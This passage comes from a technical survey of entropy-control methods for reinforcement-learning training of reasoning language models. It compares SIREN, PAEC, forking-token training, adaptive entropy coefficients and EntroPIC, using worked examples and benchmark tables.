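A token's probability is more informative when compared with the entropy at its position. A 1% token has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, which is close to average where the entropy is 4 nats but far above average where it is 0.05 nats. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) argues that neither probability nor entropy is enough alone and combines them in a Relative Surprisal Index. Its method trains only on tokens within an intermediate range of this index, which excludes both highly predictable tokens and unstable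 tail tokens. Min-p makes a simpler adjustment of the same kind, because its threshold falls when the top token is less probable.

### When the right token is in the tail

A filter based on the model's own probabilities can't distinguish good low-probability tokens from bad ones. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions where reinforcement learning had changed the distribution most, and measured how probable the trained model's top token had been in the base model. Training rarely promoted very unlikely tokens, even with DAPO, although clip-higher made such promotions substantially more common. The paper notes that these rare promotions may still matter for reasoning.

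This supports filtering, since excluding the tail would rarely block what training currently learns. But a policy gradient can only promote tokens that were sampled, so the result doesn't show that tail tokens are seldom useful. If the right step has a probability of 0.01%, it has only about an 8% chance of appearing at all in 100 groups of eight rollouts.

Filtering is riskier when it removes tokens from the reward update. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that low-probability tokens account for most of the total gradient, though they are rarely sampled, because the gradient for a sampled token is proportional to $1-\pi_\theta$. Excluding these tokens during training hurt performance.

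AEnt and TRE exclude tail tokens only from the bonus, so a tail token that appears in a successful rollout still gains probability from the reward. However, they lose the ordinary bonus's ability to make an unsampled tail token more likely. This loss is small on most problems, because the ordinary bonus would raise that token's probability along with those of about 150,000 others. It matters most on problems like those of Qu and colleagues, where the model almost never succeeds and may need a step to which it assigns very low probability.

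### How the plausible set can widen

The set of plausible tokens depends on the current policy, so it can change as training flattens the distribution. The table shows how many tokens each of three rules would keep if the tail's share of the probability grew. As before, the tail has 150,000 equally likely tokens, and the probabilities of the three sensible tokens stay in the same proportions.

| Probability in the tail | Top two | 99% nucleus | Min-p, $\kappa=0.02$ |
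|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2% | 2 | about 75,000 | 3 |
| 5% | 2 | about 120,000 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | about 147,000 | 3 |

The nucleus fails abruptly once the tail has more than 1% of the probability. The three sensible tokens then add up to less than 99%, so the nucleus must include tail tokens to reach that total. As a result, the bonus encourages the policy to move probability into the tail, which the nucleus was meant to prevent.

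TRE's scaling factor doesn't prevent this. When the tail reaches 5%, the normalised entropy is only 13% of its maximum, compared with 80% when the set contained just the three sensible tokens. But the gradient treats the set as fixed, so it doesn't account for this drop and pushes probability towards the tail tokens now in the set, much as the ordinary bonus does. SIREN also uses a nucleus, which may help explain why its entropy rose too far when Jiang and colleagues removed the component that held it near its starting level.

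Min-p is much more robust in this example, because it would admit the tail only when the tail had about 99.95% of the probability. Real tails are uneven, however, and a general flattening of the logits would let tokens in gradually. If training had the same effect as raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5, min-p would admit tokens that originally had at least 0.28% of the top token's probability, instead of at least 2%.

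A set with a fixed number of tokens can't grow, but the tokens in it can change. If the distribution becomes almost uniform, the top two tokens may both be meaningless, and the bonus would encourage an even choice between them.

Huang, Lu and colleagues describe their set as the tokens that are plausible under the pre-trained model, although they compute it from the policy's current logits. Using a frozen copy of the pre-trained model would stop the set from widening as the policy changes, but it would also exclude any good token that became plausible only during training.

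## Limiting the bonus to decision points in the response

A bonus restricted to plausible tokens still applies at every position in the response. Most positions have only one sensible continuation, such as the second half of a word. Some methods therefore concentrate the bonus on the few positions where several continuations are sensible.

### Where a response is uncertain

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote in answer to AIME questions. About half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672 nats, which is close to the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The top 20% must therefore hold at least 39% of the total entropy. Their true share is probably much larger, because it would be that low only if the positions in between were all just below 0.672 nats.

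The tokens with the highest average entropy included the kind of connectives that Cheng and colleagues call pivotal, and words such as "suppose" that introduce assumptions. The tokens with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas. Wang and colleagues call the tokens at high-entropy positions forking tokens.

They tested whether this uncertainty is useful by changing the sampling temperature separately at forking tokens and elsewhere. Lowering it at forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at forking tokens gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense. This supports treating the two kinds of position differently, though the test changed only sampling from a trained model, not training.

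The forks also mostly stay at the same positions during training. After 1,360 steps of training Qwen3-14B, 87% of the positions in the top 20% were also in the original model's top 20%, compared with 20% expected by chance.

### Training only on forking tokens

Wang and colleagues used entropy to choose which tokens the policy learns from, and added no entropy bonus. Their method is DAPO with one change: it multiplies each token's term in the objective by an indicator,

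$$\mathbb{1}[\mathcal{H}_{i,t}\ge\tau]\cdot\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},0.8,1.28)A_i\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the entropy that only 20% of the tokens in the batch reach. The reward gradient therefore acts at forking tokens only, though the other positions can still change through the shared parameters.

The comparison with ordinary DAPO used Qwen3 base models, about 17,000 mathematics problems, and responses of up to 20,480 tokens. Neither version had a KL penalty. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question.

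| Model | All tokens | Forking tokens only | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | +37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | +61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | +24% |

The gain grew with model size and was largest on AIME 2025, where the 32B model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens made it much worse. Shares of 10%, 20% and 50% gave similar results on the 8B model, and 10% was slightly worse than 20% on the larger models.

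Dropping most tokens does so little harm partly because they contribute little to the gradient. A sampled token with a probability of 99.9% gets a thousandth of the update that a very rare token would. At positions where the policy is confident, the main exceptions are rare tokens that it happens to sample. Many of these are probably noise, and the mask removes both the direct penalty for them in failed rollouts and the reward for them in successful ones.

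Keeping 20% of the tokens also led to higher overall entropy than keeping 10%, 50% or all of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that this improved exploration. But the models also wrote longer responses, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning per answer.

Other teams found smaller benefits. In the Lp-Reg comparison, forking-token training tied with clip-higher on Qwen2.5-32B with eight updates per batch. Jiang and colleagues found that forking-token training lowered the single-answer accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 44.2% to 43.3%.

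In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested forking-token training on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with only 32 training questions from the target field. It did little to prevent entropy collapse, while an ordinary entropy bonus made entropy explode late in training. Forking-token training still scored higher than the bonus in physics (36.4% against 34.4%) and programming (40.1% against 38.3%), and about the same in medicine. Its benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on keeping entropy high.

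### How SIREN applies the bonus

Wang and colleagues argue against a uniform bonus because it disturbs the confident majority of positions. They prefer clip-higher, since the tokens with high importance ratios tended to be at uncertain positions. Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, keeps an explicit entropy term but restricts it in three ways:

1. **A top-p mask within each position.** As in TRE, the trainer computes entropy only within a nucleus of top-ranked tokens, here those that make up a share $p$ of the probability. Call this entropy $\mathcal{H}'$.
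2. **A peak-entropy mask across positions.** Within each response, the trainer ranks the positions by $\mathcal{H}'$ and keeps those above a chosen quantile. It then averages $\mathcal{H}'$ over all the selected positions in the batch to get $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$.
3. **An anchor.** The trainer penalises the squared distance between $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ and its value at the first training step, $\mathcal{H}_a$.

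The objective is

$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{PO}}(\theta)-\lambda\big(\bar{\mathcal{H}}-\mathcal{H}_a\big)^2.$$

The penalty's entropy gradient is $2\lambda(\mathcal{H}_a-\bar{\mathcal{H}})\nabla\bar{\mathcal{H}}$, so it works like an entropy bonus whose coefficient is $2\lambda(\mathcal{H}_a-\bar{\mathcal{H}})$. If the anchor $\mathcal{H}_a$ is 1 nat and $\lambda$ is 0.005, as in the main experiment, the coefficient is 0.004 when the selected positions average 0.6 nats and zero when they average 1 nat. At 3 nats it is −0.02, which pushes entropy down.

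The masks apply only to the entropy term, so the reward gradient still acts at every position. A noise token in a failed rollout can therefore be penalized wherever it appears, unlike in forking-token training. Averaging the entropy bonus over only the selected positions also gives each of them more weight. If SIREN selects a fifth of the positions, each gets five times the weight it would have in an average over the whole response.

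The selected words only partly resemble decision points. On eight MATH500 questions they included "Given", "To" and "Consider", but also "The", "sum" and "equation".

### A larger gain in votes than in single answers

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. "Single answer" is the share of individual responses that are correct. "Majority vote" is the share of problems for which the most common answer is correct. It uses 32 responses per problem on the AIME and AMC sets and eight on the others.

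| Training | Majority vote | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.7% | 44.2% |
| Plain bonus, $\lambda=0.001$ | 49.2% | 44.5% |
| KL-Cov | 49.5% | 44.5% |
| Forking tokens only | 49.8% | 43.3% |
| SIREN | 54.6% | 46.1% |
| SIREN without the top-p mask | 49.2% | 43.1% |
| SIREN without the peak-entropy mask | 48.9% | 44.0% |
| SIREN's anchor alone | 52.3% | 43.6% |
| SIREN without the anchor, $\lambda=0.0001$ | 44.3% | 30.6% |

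SIREN beat the plain bonus by 5.4 points on majority-vote accuracy but by only 1.6 on single-answer accuracy. About three fifths of the 5.4-point gain comes from five extra problems out of the 60 in the two AIME sets. On AIME 2024, SIREN's lead was 10 points on the majority vote but only 0.4 on single answers.

The two metrics can differ this much because a vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose 30% of a model's responses to a problem are right. If another 40% agree on one wrong answer, the vote picks a wrong answer. If the wrong answers are instead split evenly among seven values, each gets 10% and the vote picks the right one. Greater variety can therefore improve the vote without making any single response more likely to be right.

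Majority voting can also hide damage from noise. When Jiang and colleagues removed the anchor and entropy rose too far, accuracy on MATH500 was 59.9% for single answers but 81.8% for the majority vote. With the anchor, the figures were 81.9% and 85.0%. The single-answer score is the relevant one for a user who asks only once.

The results for SIREN's components are harder to interpret. The anchor alone did better on the vote than the anchor with either mask, but the anchor with both masks did best. This would be surprising if each mask helped by itself, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its accuracy on the test sets, which creates the same bias as in Shen's comparison.

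SIREN also led on two other models. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it scored 45.1% on the vote and 37.0% on single answers, compared with 42.3% and 36.3% without a bonus. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the vote score from 7.7% to 10.5%. The pass@k results were mixed on the hardest problems. With 256 attempts, SIREN was best on AIME 2025 but slightly worse than some other methods on AIME 2024.

During the 7B run, entropy at the selected positions changed from its initial level. Overall entropy rose slightly between steps 50 and 80, then gradually fell and settled above the levels of the plain runs. With $\lambda=0.001$ instead of 0.005, SIREN had little control over entropy, so the anchor still needs a suitable coefficient.

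### Adding entropy to the advantage

Cheng and colleagues, who had found higher entropy at pivotal words and in reflective sentences, use entropy to change the size of reward updates. They add a term to each token's advantage:

$$A_t^{\text{new}}=A_t+\min\Big(\alpha\mathcal{H}_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\Big),$$

with $\kappa=2$ and, for GRPO, $\alpha=0.4$. As mentioned earlier, no gradient flows through the added term.

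Suppose the advantage is +1. At a position with 0.2 nats of entropy, the new advantage is 1.08. At 1.25 nats or more, the cap applies and the new advantage is 1.5. For a failed rollout with an advantage of −1, the new advantages are −0.92 and −0.5. The method therefore strengthens rewards and weakens punishments at uncertain positions.

The bonus has a smaller average effect than one would expect from these numbers. Below the cap, it is the same for every token the policy could sample at a given position, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. If the cap applies to both successes and failures, then with GRPO's normalised advantages the bonus multiplies the average update by $1.5-p$, where $p$ is the share of correct rollouts for the prompt. This factor is 1.375 for a problem the policy solves one time in eight and 0.625 for one it solves seven times in eight.

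At very uncertain positions, then, the term shifts effort from easy problems to hard ones. This calculation assumes large groups and fresh rollouts. Small groups, clipping and repeated updates could give the term other effects, and Cheng and colleagues did not separate these effects.

Across four mathematics benchmarks, the term raised the average single-answer accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 1.8 points with GRPO and 3.4 points with PPO. Adding an ordinary bonus to GRPO raised accuracy by 0.9 points. The term also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 1.8 points with GRPO. With PPO and the term, Qwen2.5-7B solved 17 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, up from 13 with PPO alone.

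The term shrank during training as the policy grew more confident. Responses kept getting longer after those from plain GRPO had started to shorten, and the two had similar rates of repetition. Jiang and colleagues did not reproduce the improvement in their setting. Their version of the method scored 46.4% on the majority vote and 43.5% on single answers, both lower than the scores from training without a bonus. They limited training responses to 3,072 tokens, which may have reduced the benefit of longer reasoning.

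### A floor instead of an anchor

PAEC, the method of Yang and colleagues, restricts a bonus to uncertain positions but gives each position a weight instead of selecting or excluding it. It first keeps the top-ranked tokens that make up 85% of the probability, up to a maximum of 10,000 tokens. The score for position $i$ is then

$$s_i=\frac{\mathcal{H}'_i}{\ln|K_i|}+0.3\cdot\frac{2\pi^{(2)}}{\pi^{(1)}+\pi^{(2)}},$$

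where $K_i$ is the set of kept tokens, $\mathcal{H}'_i$ is their entropy after rescaling, and $\pi^{(1)}$ and $\pi^{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities. If $K_i$ contains only one token, the score is zero. The first part measures entropy as a share of the maximum for that set. The second part is largest when the top two tokens are equally likely.

A position's weight is $1/(1+e^{-12(s_i-\tau)})$, where $s_i$ is its score and $\tau$ is the 80th percentile of the scores in the response. A position that scores $\tau$ gets a weight of 0.5, and one that scores 0.1 lower gets 0.23. The trainer treats the weights as constants because training could otherwise raise the weighted average by shifting weight towards positions that were already uncertain, without increasing the entropy at any of them.

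PAEC's objective combines a small bonus with a penalty that applies only when entropy is too low:

$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\bar{\mathcal{H}}-\mu\big[\max(0,\mathcal{H}_{\text{low}}-\bar{\mathcal{H}})\big]^2.$$

Here $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ is the weighted average entropy, and the floor $\mathcal{H}_{\text{low}}$ is a fixed fraction of the mean of $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ over the first four steps. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0008 and $\mu$ to 0.004. When $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ is 0.1 nats below the floor, the penalty raises the effective bonus coefficient from 0.0008 to 0.0016.

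They tested the method on five mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives the majority-vote score followed by single-answer accuracy.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.5% / 30.3% | 71.9% / 60.4% |
| Plain bonus | 37.0% / 31.1% | 69.7% / 59.5% |
| PAEC | 41.6% / 32.7% | 75.2% / 62.0% |

The pattern resembles SIREN's. On the smaller model, PAEC beat the plain bonus by 4.6 points on the vote but by only 1.6 on single answers, where a bonus with an adaptive coefficient came within 0.3 points of PAEC. Yang and colleagues chose checkpoints using AIME 2023, which is separate from the test sets. Two of the baseline vote scores on AIME 2026, 9.5% and 9.8%, are impossible with a single vote on each of 30 problems, but rounding them to the nearest possible score would barely change the averages.

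Both parts of the method seemed to help. The vote fell to 38.8% without the floor and to 38.3% without the position weights. Lowering the threshold from the 80th percentile to the 30th reduced it to 36.6%, slightly below the plain bonus.

The average weight rose during training from about 0.32 to 0.45, so the weights became less selective. This could happen if the threshold score falls as the policy grows confident. A completely certain position gets a weight of 0.03 when the threshold is 0.3, but 0.35 when the threshold is 0.05. Yang and colleagues note that their score doesn't measure whether a position affects the rest of the solution.

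### When noise outranks a fork

High entropy is a reasonable sign of a decision point only while noise is rare. The table compares an even choice between two sensible tokens with positions that have only one sensible token and a growing share of probability in the tail. As before, the tail consists of 150,000 equally likely tokens. The middle column uses entropy over the 85% set without a maximum size, since SIREN ranks positions that way.

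| Position | Full entropy (nats) | Entropy of the 85% set (nats) | PAEC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely sensible tokens | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.30 |
| One sensible token, 10% in the tail | 1.52 | 0 | 0 |
| One sensible token, 20% in the tail | 2.88 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| One sensible token, 50% in the tail | 6.65 | 5.44 | 0.09 |
| No sensible token, uniform tail | 11.92 | 11.76 | 1.30 |

Full entropy, which Wang et al. and Cheng et al. use, already ranks the position with 10% noise above the fork. The top-p mask prevents this until the tail has more than 15% of the probability. PAEC's score is the most resistant to this error because it divides by the maximum entropy for the set and compares the top two tokens, but it can't distinguish a real fork from a flat distribution.

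Noise early in a response can also push the positions after it to the top of the uncertainty ranking. Suppose each of 3,072 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being noise, and the model's predictions stay highly uncertain after the first noise token. In 91% of responses, that token appears within the first 80% of the text, leaving more than a fifth of the positions after it. A mask that keeps the most uncertain 20% of positions could then select only from those.

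With an ordinary bonus, this would raise entropy at the positions that need it least. With SIREN's anchor, $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ rises above its starting value as noisy positions enter the selection, and the penalty then lowers entropy at those positions. This is consistent with SIREN failing when its anchor was removed and both masks were kept. The protection is incomplete because the anchor controls only the average. With an anchor of 1 nat, for example, the penalty is zero if 90% of the selected positions have zero entropy and the other 10% have 10 nats.

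PAEC has no equivalent protection. Its floor stops acting when entropy is high, but its bonus continues to push entropy up. The small coefficient and the position scores reduce the risk but do not set an upper limit on entropy.

Forking-token training and the entropy-based advantage don't reward entropy directly, so neither creates the same incentive for noise. Neither has any effect in groups where every rollout fails, but noise can still distort both methods. Wang and colleagues' threshold applies to a whole batch, so if a fifth of the batch's tokens came from broken responses, those responses could account for the entire reward gradient. SIREN and PAEC set their thresholds within each response, so they still select some positions in healthy responses. Cheng and colleagues' term would halve the penalty for tokens in failed rollouts wherever noise raised entropy enough to reach the cap.

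The rest of the training set-up seems to matter as much as the masks. Without its floor, PAEC also restricts the bonus to plausible tokens and uncertain positions, and its coefficient is eight times that of SIREN without its anchor. Yet it scored 31.2% on single answers, slightly above plain GRPO, while SIREN without its anchor lost a third of its accuracy. Yang and colleagues used a smaller model, an upper clipping limit of 1.2 instead of 1.28, and four updates per batch instead of 16. Any of these, or PAEC's more resistant position scores, could explain why PAEC's bonus remained usable and SIREN's did not.

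## Adjusting the strength of the bonus during training

Even when a bonus is limited to plausible tokens or uncertain positions, its strength still has to be chosen, and the right strength changes as the model learns. Several methods therefore measure entropy during training and adjust how strongly they influence it.

### Why a fixed coefficient loses its balance

The reward usually lowers entropy and the bonus raises it, so entropy holds steady only where the two cancel. Suppose a position has two sensible tokens, and choosing the better one raises the chance of a correct answer by $d$. If the reward and the bonus have the same weight per token, they cancel when

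$$\frac{\pi_{\text{better}}}{\pi_{\text{worse}}}=e^{d/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.005$ and a difference of 1.5 percentage points, the better token's probability settles at 95% and the entropy at 0.19 nats. If the difference shrinks to 0.5 points with the same coefficient, the better token's probability settles at 73% and the entropy triples to 0.58 nats.

The difference in expected reward between two tokens can shrink when the model learns to recover from the worse choice. It can also grow, for example when the model learns to finish a solution that only one of the tokens leads to. When all rollouts for a prompt succeed or all fail, the reward contributes no gradient, but the entropy bonus still does.

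Shen saw this kind of change in a GRPO run with a constant bonus. Entropy was stable until about step 200, then fluctuated sharply while performance levelled off. In his main comparison, instability appeared at around step 175, after the model had seen each training problem about 12 times. Many groups of rollouts may have been entirely correct by then, which would have weakened the reward gradient, but Shen did not measure this.

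Verma's stronger claim that no constant bonus works (chapter 41) rests on two runs of a search agent based on Qwen3-4B. With the larger bonus, entropy exploded and the output became incoherent. He gives conflicting accounts of the run with the smaller bonus. According to one table, the pressure towards collapse returned, while according to another, entropy exploded more slowly, after a temporary peak in accuracy. He doesn't report the bonus coefficient for either run.

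Two small runs can't rule out every constant coefficient, and Cui and colleagues found one that kept entropy stable, although it didn't improve accuracy. Later in the same book, Verma himself lists a bonus of about 0.001 among the remedies for entropy collapse. The safer conclusion is that a coefficient that works early in a run may not work later.

### Learning the coefficient

The idea of adjusting the coefficient automatically comes from robotics. The first version of soft actor-critic used a fixed coefficient, or temperature. Later in 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues made it adjustable by setting a target entropy $\mathcal{H}_{\text{tar}}$ and updating the coefficient after each step:

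$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\eta_\lambda(\mathcal{H}_{\text{tar}}-\mathcal{H}_k),$$

where $\mathcal{H}_k$ is the entropy at step $k$ and $\eta_\lambda$ sets how fast the coefficient moves. The coefficient rises while entropy is below the target and falls while it is above.

Skywork-OR1, a 2025 project that trained open reasoning models, brought a similar controller to language models. As Jin and colleagues describe it, the trainer keeps a running value $c_k$ and applies it only when entropy is too low:

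$$\lambda_k=\begin{cases}c_k&\text{if }\mathcal{H}_k<\mathcal{H}_{\text{tar}},\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+\eta_\lambda&\text{if }\mathcal{H}_k<\mathcal{H}_{\text{tar}},\\c_k-\eta_\lambda&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The running value $c_k$ changes by the same amount whether entropy misses the target by 0.01 nats or by 1. The switch is the more important safeguard, because it removes the bonus as soon as entropy reaches the target, even if $c_k$ has grown large. The formula omits a floor at zero, which the rule needs. Without it, $c_k$ could become negative during a long period of high entropy, and the bonus would then reduce entropy further once entropy fell below the target.

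In Jin and colleagues' experiment, this controller held entropy near its starting value of 0.37 nats, which they measured on 1,000 training prompts and used as the target. Entropy probably dipped early because the controller starts weak and needs time to build up. The controller raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points, and Jin and colleagues' own method of reweighting successful rollouts averaged about 0.3 points more.

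### AEnt's band

Shen's AEnt combines its clamped entropy, which leaves out the least likely tokens, with an adjustable coefficient. It aims for a band instead of a single target:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\operatorname{clip}\Big(\lambda_k+\eta_\lambda\max(\mathcal{H}_{\text{low}}-\tilde{\mathcal{H}}_k,0)-\eta_\lambda\max(\tilde{\mathcal{H}}_k-\mathcal{H}_{\text{high}},0),\ \lambda_{\text{low}},\ \lambda_{\text{high}}\Big).$$

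The coefficient changes only when the clamped entropy $\tilde{\mathcal{H}}_k$ is outside the band, in proportion to its distance from the band. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Shen set the band to 0.15–0.24 nats, $\eta_\lambda$ to 0.002 and the coefficient's limits to 0.0006 and 0.009. The coefficient started at 0.002 and stayed there for the first two passes through the training data.

The table traces four updates under these settings. The entropy values are invented for illustration.

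| Step | Clamped entropy (nats) | Position relative to the band | Change in $\lambda$ | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 below | +0.00010 | 0.00210 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.03 below | +0.00006 | 0.00216 |
| 3 | 0.20 | Inside | 0 | 0.00216 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.06 above | −0.00012 | 0.00204 |

At step 4, entropy is already too high, but the coefficient is still above its starting value. A rule that accumulates corrections tends to overshoot like this because it keeps strengthening the bonus until entropy has recovered. The band reduces the overshoot a little, because the coefficient stops rising once entropy reaches the band's lower edge.

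The rule reacts much faster when entropy explodes than when it collapses. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the coefficient can rise by at most 0.0003 per step and needs at least 24 steps to go from 0.002 to its upper limit. If entropy jumps to 1 nat, a single update cuts the coefficient from 0.002 to its lower limit.

Even at that lower limit, the bonus still pushes entropy up. AEnt can weaken this pressure but can't reverse it, so it relies on the reward to bring entropy back down. If noise has already made every rollout in most groups fail, little reward signal is left. This didn't happen in Shen's runs, because the adjustable coefficient prevented the sharp rise in entropy that occurred with a constant one.

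### EntroPIC's weights

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, control entropy without paying any bonus. Their method changes how strongly the policy learns from successes and failures, using proportional-integral control, a standard technique from engineering. The proportional part responds to the current error and the integral part to the sum of past errors:

$$\alpha_k=K_p(\mathcal{H}_k-\mathcal{H}_{\text{tar}})+K_i\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}(\mathcal{H}_j-\mathcal{H}_{\text{tar}}).$$

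The trainer multiplies positive advantages by $1+\alpha_k$ and negative ones by $1-\alpha_k$, but only for sampled tokens with a probability above 95%. It keeps $\alpha_k$ between −1 and 1.

In the main experiments, $K_p$ was 1, $K_i$ was 0.01 and the target was 0.1 nats. If entropy is 0.08 nats and the past errors sum to −1, then $\alpha_k=-0.02-0.01=-0.03$. A confident token gets 97% of its usual reinforcement in a successful rollout and 103% of its usual punishment in a failed one, so the policy becomes slightly less certain. When entropy is above the target, the signs reverse. An appendix describes $\alpha$ as rising when entropy falls, which contradicts the formula and the published code.

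Yang, Xu and colleagues present the 95% threshold as a simplification, but it is probably essential. If the trainer reweighted every token, $\alpha$ would act mostly as a change of baseline. With large groups and fresh rollouts, it would multiply a prompt's average update by

$$1+\alpha(1-2p),$$

where $p$ is the share of correct rollouts. At $p=0.5$ it would have no effect. At $p=7/8$, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 would shrink the update by 15%, which would normally slow the fall in entropy just when the controller was trying to lower it. The threshold avoids this problem, because the likely token then gets different treatment from its alternatives. This agrees with a test in which they applied the weights to all tokens, to those above 50% and to those above 95%. The 95% threshold gave the most stable training.

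### What the integral term adds

The paper's two main theorems concern when entropy reaches the target. Under the first, proportional control is enough for on-policy training, in which every update uses fresh rollouts. The second covers off-policy training, in which the trainer reuses rollouts from an older policy and proportional control leaves a permanent error that only the integral term removes.

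Proportional control leaves a permanent error because it sets $\alpha$ to zero when entropy is on target. Suppose training steadily lowers entropy and an $\alpha$ of −0.02 would exactly cancel the fall. With $K_p=1$, proportional control produces that value only when entropy is 0.02 nats too low, so a target of 0.1 gives an actual entropy of 0.08. With the integral term, $\alpha$ can stay at −0.02 after the current error has gone, because the past errors have added up to −2, the equivalent of 200 steps at 0.01 nats below the target.

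The same reasoning casts doubt on the first theorem. Its proof assumes that entropy does not drift once it reaches the target and $\alpha$ is zero. But entropy fell in Yang, Xu and colleagues' own on-policy GRPO run, so it can drift steadily there too. Proportional control alone would then miss the target.

The algebra in the proofs also has problems. If every token had the same advantage, the average policy gradient would be zero and entropy would not change, but the formula in the first proof gives a decrease. The extension to confident tokens sums over pairs of different tokens above the threshold. With a threshold of 95%, only one token per position can qualify, so the sum is zero and the formula implies that the controller has no effect. The theorems therefore support the method less strongly than the experiments do.

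### How the controllers compared

For the main experiments, Yang, Xu and colleagues briefly trained Qwen3-8B-Base on worked examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They excluded problems that the model had answered correctly in all of eight attempts or in none. This filter helps the controller, because EntroPIC scales advantages and so has no effect in groups with identical rewards.

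The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts on the AIME and AMC sets, or in four attempts on the others.

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, fresh rollouts | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Skywork-OR1's controller, fresh rollouts | 56.9% | 75.2% |
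| EntroPIC, fresh rollouts | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| GRPO, reused rollouts | 49.3% | 69.4% |
| EntroPIC, proportional term only, reused rollouts | 52.2% | 72.2% |
| EntroPIC, both terms, reused rollouts | 54.7% | 73.2% |

With fresh rollouts, GRPO's entropy fell substantially after 1,000 steps, and its scores then declined. Skywork-OR1's controller kept entropy above the target, which is consistent with its one-sided design, while EntroPIC kept it near the target throughout. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues designed to prevent entropy collapse, caused entropy to rise uncontrollably in this setting. With reused rollouts, the proportional term alone did not hold entropy at the target, as the second theorem predicts, and adding the integral term raised average accuracy by 2.5 points.

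EntroPIC's lead over Skywork-OR1's controller comes mostly from the small AIME and AMC sets. It scored slightly lower on two of the other three benchmarks, with Omni-MATH the exception. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In a separate test with the same target of 0.1 nats, EntroPIC averaged 57.4% after 2,000 steps and solved only 72.5% of problems at least once, below GRPO's 73.2% in the main comparison. The two EntroPIC results may differ because of training length or chance.

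Two further tests suggest that the controller works in more than one set-up. At a sampling temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6, EntroPIC beat GRPO by about 4 points on both measures. When Yang, Xu and colleagues switched the controller on late in a GRPO run, shortly before entropy would have collapsed, entropy stabilised and the scores improved.

EntroPIC also trained OpenReasoning-Nemotron, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and compared the result with two published models built on the same original. EntroPIC's version averaged 65.4% on nine mathematics benchmarks, while the other two averaged 63.7% and 62.1%. This is weaker evidence about entropy control because the other teams used their own training methods.

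They acknowledge that the method may add little when training with fresh rollouts already keeps entropy stable.

### The right number for the wrong reason

All of these controllers act on average entropy, so they can't distinguish real alternatives from noise with the same entropy. A policy with one sensible token per position could meet a target of 0.1 nats by putting 0.55% of its probability in the tail at each position. About 99.6% of its 1,000-token responses would then contain at least one noise token.

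A controller could replace useful uncertainty with noise. As the model learns which of two approaches works, it becomes more certain when choosing between them, and average entropy falls. The controller then raises entropy again. If it does so in a way that rewards noise, randomness from tail tokens can replace the lost uncertainty while the logged entropy stays flat.

How likely this is depends on what the controller adjusts. Suppose a policy gives 96% to one token, 3% to a reasonable alternative and the remaining 1% to 150,000 tail tokens combined. Raising entropy means lowering the top token's logit and raising the others. The table shows how much of the total upward push on the logits goes to the tail.

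| What raises entropy | Share of the upward push that goes to the tail |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bonus, as in Skywork-OR1 | 63% |
| AEnt's bonus, keeping 67% of the vocabulary | 53% |
| EntroPIC, weakening the top token | 25% |
| Bonus over the top two tokens only | 0% |

EntroPIC pushes up each alternative token in proportion to that token's probability, so the tail gets only its existing share of what the top token loses. An ordinary bonus also multiplies each probability by how surprising the token is, which favours the tail. As before, these shares matter mainly because the logits share parameters, and the tail can gain some probability even when its share is 0%.

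EntroPIC's main experiments sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which also gives some protection against noise. It suppresses rare tokens, turning odds of one in a million into one in ten billion. Holding entropy steady at that temperature doesn't show that EntroPIC would keep out noise at a higher one, although the test at 1.0 is encouraging because accuracy rose too.

The methods also differ in what they can do once entropy is too high. Skywork-OR1's controller only switches its bonus off, and AEnt only weakens it. SIREN's anchor, which works like a proportional controller, reverses sign and pushes entropy down. EntroPIC also pushes entropy down, by strengthening confident tokens, but it is better suited to preventing an explosion than to ending one. After an explosion, few positions have a token above 95% probability, and many groups have no differences in reward, so its correction would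 apply to almost no tokens.

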